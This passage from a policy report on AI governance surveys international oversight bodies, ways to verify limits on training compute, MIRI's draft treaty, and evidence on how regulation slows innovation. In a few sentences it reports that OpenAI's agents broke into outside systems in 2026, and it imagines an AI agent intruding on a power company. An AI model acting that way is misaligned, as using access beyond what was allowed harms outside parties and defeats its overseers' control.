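Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four of them are especially relevant to oversight:

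| Job | Precedent | Closest AI equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The UN's scientific panel |
| Set standards and certify that countries meet them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Separate national and regional rules |
| Verify limits | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None |
| Do research jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A network of national institutes that compares testing methods |

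Ho and colleagues would let one organisation both set standards and monitor compliance. There is a case for separating these jobs, because standards work best when many countries adopt them, while a limit on frontier training could start with the few countries where it takes place.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments have made the most progress on scientific consensus. The UN General Assembly established its panel in August 2025, and the 40 members first met in March 2026. They wrote their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). By comparison, Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. The UN panel also published its brief on the Hugging Face breach only two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

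The UN's AI panel can assess evidence, but it cannot inspect companies or give orders to developers. It also needs governments to accept its findings without letting them dictate the science, a balance that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes as fragile. The IPCC handles this partly by having governments approve its summaries line by line, while requiring the summaries to stay consistent with the underlying science. That would be difficult for AI because the evidence may be out of date before governments finish approving a summary.

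The panel presented its preliminary report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies and academics discussed safety, human oversight and poorer countries' access to AI. The meeting ended with calls for cooperation rather than binding rules. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

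### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation offers a model with stronger enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits national authorities, and countries can refuse flights from places with inadequate oversight. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, summarise a 2023 plan for a similar International AI Organization. It would certify countries that adopted and enforced AI regulation meeting a shared standard. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to them.

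This would put heavy pressure on a small country that wanted to attract reckless developers, but much less on the United States or China, because few governments could afford to stop buying American software or Chinese electronics. The plan also excludes military and intelligence systems, so a government could avoid oversight by running its most dangerous project through the army.

Countries would first have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions' rules cover similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. A certifier could accept different rules that gave similar protection, but it would need a good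 way to compare them.

### Joint research and the network of institutes

Ho and colleagues propose an AI safety project similar to CERN, where countries share equipment that few could afford alone. The project would have its own computing power and access to leading models. Companies might refuse that access because researchers could copy a model or learn how to build one. The project could still do useful work on tests using models that stay on a company's servers, or study the internal workings of older models. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous models.

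The existing arrangement is much smaller. In November 2024, national AI institutes formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026), the British member, lists the others as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The members compare ways of testing AI, and met in Seoul in 2026.

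Common tests would make it easier for one country to trust another's results. But the network has no power to inspect models or set binding rules, and China is not a member. The network's members also represent national governments, and the American institute, CAISI, said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

### Counting chips and computations

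An agreement to limit AI training would need inspectors to count chips, visit data centres and check developers' reports of large training runs. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days, these chips could perform about 10^25 operations. If the company's reports account for only 6 × 10^24, it must explain the other 4 × 10^24, which is more than DeepSeek needed to train V3.

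New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them, but existing chips are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest combining supply records, electricity data, whistleblower reports and intelligence to locate them. Checking only the sites a government declares is not enough. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites.

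Inspectors must also determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips could later reduce the number of visits, but engineers still have to develop it.

Lower limits on training compute are harder to enforce. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. They would use roughly 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. A run of 10^24 operations would take about 1,000 H100s running for a month, which a government could hide in an ordinary building.

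Better algorithms make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project that needed 1,000 chips today would need about 12 in four years.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating an AI body similar to the IAEA. The comparison works well for hardware because nuclear weapons and frontier AI both require scarce materials or equipment from a few suppliers and usually involve large industrial sites. In both cases, much of the equipment also has peaceful uses, so inspectors have to check how people use it.

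The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) model of inspection works badly for software. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for a possible bomb, and better design cannot shrink that amount threefold every year, as better algorithms can shrink the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment by swabbing for traces, but a chip used for a forbidden training run looks like any other chip.

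The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept theirs. An AI agreement, by contrast, would have to restrain the leading powers themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

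Even the IAEA cannot punish a violator. It can report one to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. If either of them broke an AI agreement, the other's main response would probably be to resume its own programme.

### How long an agreement could last

That threat deters cheating only if there is still time to carry it out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower in this model needs a year to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to learn from them as the gap closes.

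During a joint pause, both countries keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work after two years, it could catch up in under six months. So inspectors would have to watch more closely, and eventually the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving monitoring costs would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling them would make it unworkable from the start.

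The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public. According to Gan, the plan includes a verified five-year pause, almost twice as long as the agreement would last even with the cheaper monitoring. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the exact dates mean little. But if the warning time shortens because computing power grows, an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

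Evenly matched rivals are harder to deter. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues also find that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

### The strictest draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The coalition would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which would need its approval. People could still use existing models.

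Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could not quickly break the main limit. But better algorithms would weaken this protection, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

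The coalition would respond to holdouts with export controls, then sanctions, then unspecified "other means", which could include sabotage or force. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and governments had controls against misuse.

A coalition that tracks researchers and decides who may train a model could abuse its power, especially if no one can overrule its two leading members. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty carries some authoritarian risk, but argue that the alternative is worse because between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This argument is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because if it is many decades away, the surveillance would begin long before it prevented anything.

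AI progress may also have made part of the draft treaty outdated. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. But they warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. Anthropic's models already write much of the company's code, so limiting training alone might no longer be enough.

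### Starting with a few countries

Broad treaties are usually slow. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before signing it in 1993, and it took effect only in 1997. If Christiano's three-year warning is right, that is far too long. Governments agreed much faster on the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, signing it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Agreement was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes could be developed. Frontier AI also has few producers but no obvious substitute.

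Ho et al., Trager et al. and Scher et al. all suggest that a few leading states could begin international oversight. Scher et al. estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. The two countries could use that time to recruit others, for example by offering access to chips. Ho et al. warn that starting with a small group can make it harder to recruit other countries later, because they had no part in writing the rules.

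Governments may still refuse inspections that could expose military or commercial secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring could reduce this problem. Counting chips also reveals less than examining code. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. MIRI's draft could also start with transparency measures and add stricter limits as political support grows.

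As a first step, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the channel could help Beijing find out whether the intrusion was an accident before retaliating. The channel would not limit the AI systems either country could build.

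At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Those limits slow China, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track.

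## What precaution costs innovation

A precaution can work exactly as intended and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Company accounts show some of the expense, but nobody records the products that the precaution delays or prevents.

### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | How it arises | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Companies pay for staff, lawyers and auditors | A developer hires a verifier |
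| Delay | A finished product waits for permission | A model spends two months in government tests |
| Discouraged entry | Founders or investors expect too much trouble | A start-up never trains a large model |
| Distorted research | Engineers favour work that the rule doesn't cover | A developer spends more computation on running a model because the law counts only training |
| Benefits forgone | People go without what the product would have done | A patient dies before a treatment arrives |

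These five costs overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice. The forgone benefits are largely the losses that delay and discouraged entry cause for everyone outside the company.

Delay may cost a frontier developer far more than compliance. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on a compliance team and expects a new model to earn $12 billion a year. A two-month delay would postpone $2 billion of revenue, a hundred times the team's annual cost. The developer may never recover that revenue if a rival releases its next model on schedule.

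### The case for letting innovation proceed

The philosopher Max More proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle because of these costs. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology, and asks them to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. They may propose a restriction only if the possible harm is severe and has a significant probability. He argued that a widely applied precautionary principle would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays, and that halting a technology also removes the chance to learn from using it.

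Adam Thierer made a similar argument in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He wrote that if governments base policy on fear of hypothetical worst cases, people get fewer services, higher prices and slower growth, and the best cases never happen. He concluded that new technologies should be legal by default. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) calls this initial default the crucial issue. That seems right where evidence is scarce, because whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose.

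In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) applied the argument to AI. Their "innovation principle" holds that most inventions help society and carry modest, reversible risks, which markets, courts and existing laws can usually handle. One of their examples is New York, where companies testing self-driving cars had to pay for a state police escort and very little testing took place. They also opposed a safety board for algorithms, arguing that existing agencies could do the work and that most algorithms make only minor decisions, such as which film to recommend.

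The strongest part of the argument is that governments might be too cautious even if everyone in them is competent. Officials who approve a disastrous product may lose their jobs, but few people will blame them if their caution prevents a cure from being invented. Small losses of growth also compound over decades.

Yet all these writers allow exceptions. Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic, and the Mercatus Center would restrict an invention if there were a compelling case that it would do serious harm. They disagree with supporters of precaution mainly about whether frontier AI should be an exception. In 2019, Castro and McLaughlin quoted an expert who thought a scientist was as likely to accidentally create a murderous AI as to accidentally build a space station out of Lego. That comparison is much less convincing after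 the incidents of 2026, which were nothing like a robot uprising but in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without anyone intending it.

Learning by doing also requires that someone can correct the mistake afterwards. Holbrook and Briggle point out in *Knowing and acting* (2013) that people who profit from acting early often don't bear all of the harm. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends, as a compromise, separate rules for particular uses of language models instead of general ones. This would suit a medical chatbot, but not a model that does harm before its release.

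### French firms with 49 workers

Some of the best evidence on how much regulation reduces innovation comes from French labour law. Firms with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. A firm with 49 workers therefore has a reason not to grow, which gives it less reason to innovate.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, tested this on 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dropped among firms with just under 50 workers. When foreign demand surged for reasons outside the firms' control, manufacturers usually patented more, but those with 45 to 49 workers increased their patenting much less.

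In an economic model fitted to the data to estimate the national effect, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits, reduce innovation by 5.7% and lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 50 years, that difference in growth would make the economy about 5% smaller. These national estimates are less certain than the drop in innovation among firms with just under 50 workers, because they depend on the model's assumptions.

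The rules reduced only incremental patents. Firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to pursue innovations big enough to justify the cost. Under AI laws with computing thresholds, a developer might similarly stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below California's limit, or decide that if it must accept the duties, it may as well go far beyond the limit. Larger jumps between models would make staged testing harder. The French results cannot show that AI companies would behave this way, but they are a good reason to increase duties gradually.

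The revenue thresholds in the FRONTIER Act are less likely to have this effect, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is very unlikely to keep its revenue below $50 million to avoid an annual audit.

### Apps and investment after the GDPR

The closest precedent in digital technology is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Authorities began enforcing it on 25 May 2018 and can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

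*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that would have become popular fell nearly as sharply as the number of others, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The economists used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps.

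The law probably caused only part of this. Google began removing outdated apps on a large scale around the same time, and Apple's store, which the law also covered, had no similar collapse. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. Those answers make the law's effect hard to dismiss, but they don't suggest that the law alone removed a third of all apps.

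Investment fell too. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study that compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, European companies had 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones. The decline was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data. The decline was largest in the first six months.

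Three of the same economists and a fourth studied the question again in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). They found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals led by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that drop was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, who presumably understood the law better. Two of the four economists had support from Data Catalyst, a technology think tank.

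*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains a weakness that all these comparisons share. The law covers foreign companies with European customers, and some firms applied it worldwide, so almost no company is unaffected enough to serve as a comparison. This can make the damage look larger or smaller than it was. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and the law moves ten from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 18% fewer deals than the United States (90 against 110), although it lost only 10%. If the law discouraged American deals as well as European ones, the comparison would understate the damage.

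Johnson concludes that most studies found the GDPR harmed firms, though the evidence on innovation is more mixed. There is much less research on how much people value the privacy they gained. The GDPR evidence is most relevant to broad AI rules, such as the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which will affect many small companies. It is less relevant to a rule for five developers, except in showing that uncertainty about how to comply can itself harm firms.

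### Waiting for drugs

Drug approval is the most-studied case of delay. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law changed.

A later reform gives better evidence. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Faster reviews might also have let through more dangerous drugs, with an estimated loss of at most 56,000 years of life. This upper limit assumes that the reform was responsible for every drug withdrawn for safety reasons and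 that none of those drugs had helped anyone. Philipson and Sun put the gain to society at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

Faster drug approval came with some loss of safety. Daniel Carpenter, who later doubted that an FDA for AI would work, found with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the result.

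The fees paid for more reviewers, and companies still had to run human trials. The reform is therefore evidence against understaffing a regulator rather than against requiring approval. This is a serious concern for the FRONTIER Act, whose July text gave its new official no budget.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of medical device whose review the FDA relaxed with types it left alone. Innovation rose, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, and severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, reports that patents rose by 15 a year from a base of eight, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, for devices that moved from the strictest class to the middle one. These increases are large in percentage terms, but the starting numbers were very small. Fiedler describes the results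 on injuries as mixed and somewhat noisy.

The study covered familiar devices with a long safety record. In a presentation of the research, Rogers describes regulation in advance as "compelling for high-risk, radical technologies", and frontier AI fits that description. The study is more useful as a guide to regulating AI later. If a type of model proves harmless over several years, the regulator should relax its rules, because liability and technical standards may then give enough protection.

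### Reactors that closed and reactors nobody built

Precaution can also kill people by taking away something they already use. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they attributed to the evacuation around the plant.

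That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the evacuation deaths had already happened. The right comparison is with the deaths a second accident would have caused, multiplied by the chance of one. That number may well be small, but the study did not estimate it. The government could also have subsidised heating for poor and elderly people.

For AI, the Japanese case mainly shows the harm of withdrawing a technology after people have come to depend on it. Holding back an unreleased model avoids this harm because nobody depends on it yet. If a regulator shut down a model that hospitals and power companies relied on, people might die, as they did in Japan. This is a reason to take precautions early rather than late, and another reason to keep staff who can work without AI.

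In the United States, critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blame it for the collapse of reactor construction after the 1970s. The commission opened in 1975, and after 1978 it permitted no new power reactors until 2012. It has an incentive to be too cautious, because it shares the blame for an accident but gets little credit for cheap electricity. NuScale says it spent about $500 million preparing its application for approval of a small reactor design.

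But the nuclear industry had other problems at the same time. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing became expensive, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may still have caused some soft costs indirectly, since builders who must redo work to meet a new rule need more supervision.

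NuScale's experience fits both explanations. Its design won approval, but its first project was cancelled in 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen by more than half and too few customers had signed up. A faster regulator would have reduced the company's costs but might not have prevented the cancellation.

Losing an industry can cause deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. If strict rules stoped even a modest number of reactors from being built, they probably led to far more American deaths than Three Mile Island, which had no confirmed deaths. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its only duty were to prevent harm. Congress tried to correct this for nuclear power in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license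 plants without unnecessarily limiting their benefits.

### What AI rules might cost, and who paid for the estimates

Estimates of how AI rules affect innovation are much weaker evidence than these studies, because most came out before the rules took effect and many came from organisations with a position to defend.

In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements of its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. The Commission was promoting the law and had commissioned the study behind these figures. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The centre is part of ITIF, the think tank that published Castro and McLaughlin's report and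 that receives money from large technology companies.

The Commission's study team objected that the centre had applied the compliance cost of high-risk systems to all AI spending. The team expected only 5–15% of systems to be high-risk. If a tenth of spending went on such systems, the centre's method would give a cost of about €3 billion. The Commission's figures may also be too low, because they measure paperwork and testing better than the loss of start-ups that are never founded.

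A 2023 analysis by The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for stricter rules, estimated that compliance for general-purpose models would cost at most slightly more than 1% of development costs. A low figure is plausible because training is so expensive, but the estimate excludes the cost of delay.

American critics worry most about differing state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a donor-funded libertarian think tank, calls a patchwork of rules costly, confusing and self-defeating. Cato wants one federal law to override the states. In an often-cited 2022 estimate, ITIF found that 50 different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate is for privacy laws covering businesses of every kind, and it assumes that every state passes one.

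The burden on frontier developers is probably much smaller. If three states each required a separate compliance team costing $5 million a year, the total would be $15 million, or less than 0.5% of the $3.3 billion a year spent by a company at the threshold of the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The burden would be much larger if fifty states imposed contradictory tests, especially if each could delay a release. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger against differing approval requirements than against differing reporting forms.

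### Do rules protect the largest companies?

Large companies can bear a fixed cost more easily than small ones. In 2019, a study for California's attorney general estimated that the state's privacy law would initially cost about $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. At those rates, a firm of five would pay $10,000 per employee, and a firm of 10,000 would pay $200.

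The GDPR's compliance costs seem to have fallen disproportionately on smaller firms and made markets more concentrated. Yun (2024) found both effects in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation*, a review of 31 studies. Johnson reaches a similar conclusion about the companies that supply websites with data services, although websites reduced their use of outside suppliers only briefly.

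The cost of training had already concentrated frontier AI in a few companies before anyone regulated it. Reporting requirements that cost a few million dollars will not keep out a company that can afford to build a leading model. The bipartisan draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also applied its safety framework requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

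Requiring approval before release is more likely to protect the leading AI companies. They have the money to wait, they know the officials, and the tests may come to resemble their existing practices. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023, rivals suspected he wanted to keep them out of the market. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI evidently no longer saw licensing as an advantage. This weakens the suspicion but does not remove it, since a company can oppose a law and still benefit once it passes.

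Developers that publish their models' weights have the strongest objection to precautionary rules. A rule that requires a company to be able to withdraw its model would exclude them completely, however little paperwork it involved, because published weights can't be recalled. Legislators who want such a rule should defend it as a restriction on publishing dangerous models, and apply it only where tests give reason to think a model is dangerous.

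### Falling behind China

Castro and McLaughlin warned that countries that regulate AI out of fear will lose competitiveness. American opponents of regulation usually have China in mind as the competitor. They argue that if the United States slows down, China will build the most powerful systems, with less concern for safety or freedom.

How much a rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or training. If every American model spent a month in testing before release while its developer kept training the next one, the lead in released models, perhaps four to eight months, would shrink by one month and then stay there. A ban on training would keep shrinking the lead, and by the AI Futures Project's figures, China could catch up in about a year. Slower releases might also reduce the revenue that pays for research, so testing could shrink the lead somewhat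 further over time.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register generative AI services before offering them to the public. It had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Officials care largely about political content, so this is not a model for governing catastrophic risk. But DeepSeek caught up with American companies under these rules, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the shortage of advanced chips as its main problem, rather than regulation or money.

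Some safety rules would help preserve an American lead. A thief who copies a model's weights gains months of progress at once, so requiring developers to protect the weights serves national security even if the model poses no other danger. The competition argument is therefore good against a long unilateral halt but much weaker against security requirements, incident reports and short tests.

### Steering, trust and accidents

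Defenders of regulation reply that it can improve innovation as well as reduce it. The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that environmental rules can push companies to find better methods. American limits on car exhaust, for example, made manufacturers adopt the catalytic converter in the 1970s. A law that rewarded reliable monitoring could create a similar market for AI safety tools. But engineers who work on the required technology have less time for other projects, so a new invention does not prove that the rule was worthwhile.

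Rules might also make people more willing to use AI. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI governance, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and fewer than half were willing to trust it. But survey answers are weak evidence of what people do, and more than a billion people already use AI. Trust probably matters more to hospitals and banks, which need to show others that a product is safe.

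The better reply is that accidents can also slow innovation. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, investors lost interest, and the agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Technical problems also held the field back, so the accident does not explain the whole delay. In AI, OpenAI had to pause training its most capable models after its agents' behaviour became public in 2026.

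Careful companies can sometimes escape the damage from a rival's accident. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the service. Waymo kept operating in the same city and expanded. People could see that Waymo's cars had a different record. The public would find it harder to distinguish one frontier model from another after a serious disaster, so careful AI developers have more reason to want minimum standards for their rivals.

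### Where three benefits came from

Frontier rules apply to only a handful of developers, which is the most common defence of them. But they could still reduce the benefits of advanced AI, which matter more to the public than how many companies are regulated.

A law about general-purpose models would not cover Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasting model, which only predicts weather, even though Google is a frontier developer. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day of useful warning could save many lives.

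A limit on computing power alone would be less reliable. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time. That is a five-thousandth of California's threshold but above the 10^22 at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require approval, and a successor could easily need more.

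Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, also falls outside frontier rules. Insilico Medicine began the project in 2019, using specialised software to choose a biological target and design a molecule. The company gave the drug to the first patient in its final stage of trials in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026), and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years. Nearly all the remaining time will go to testing the drug in people. A two-month wait for a new AI model would add little to this decade-long process, unless researchers were waiting for the model before starting.

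In 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (2026) described in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

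These results came from the kind of model that frontier rules are meant to cover, and at least two came from models the public could not use. A law that applied only to released models would not have delayed those two, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use could have. A few months' delay would have mattered little for a conjecture that had been open for 167 years, but a ban on training more powerful models might have postponed all three results indefinitely.

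Rules for the largest developers would therefore spare most companies and many valuable specialised systems, but not the general-purpose models behind some of the fastest scientific progress. The benefits and dangers of those models are also hard to separate. The companies that proved these theorems found weaknesses in cryptography in the same year. If future medicines depend on such models, a long halt could prevent some of the gains in lifespan that carry so much weight in Jones's calculations. A month of testing would put far less of those gains at risk.
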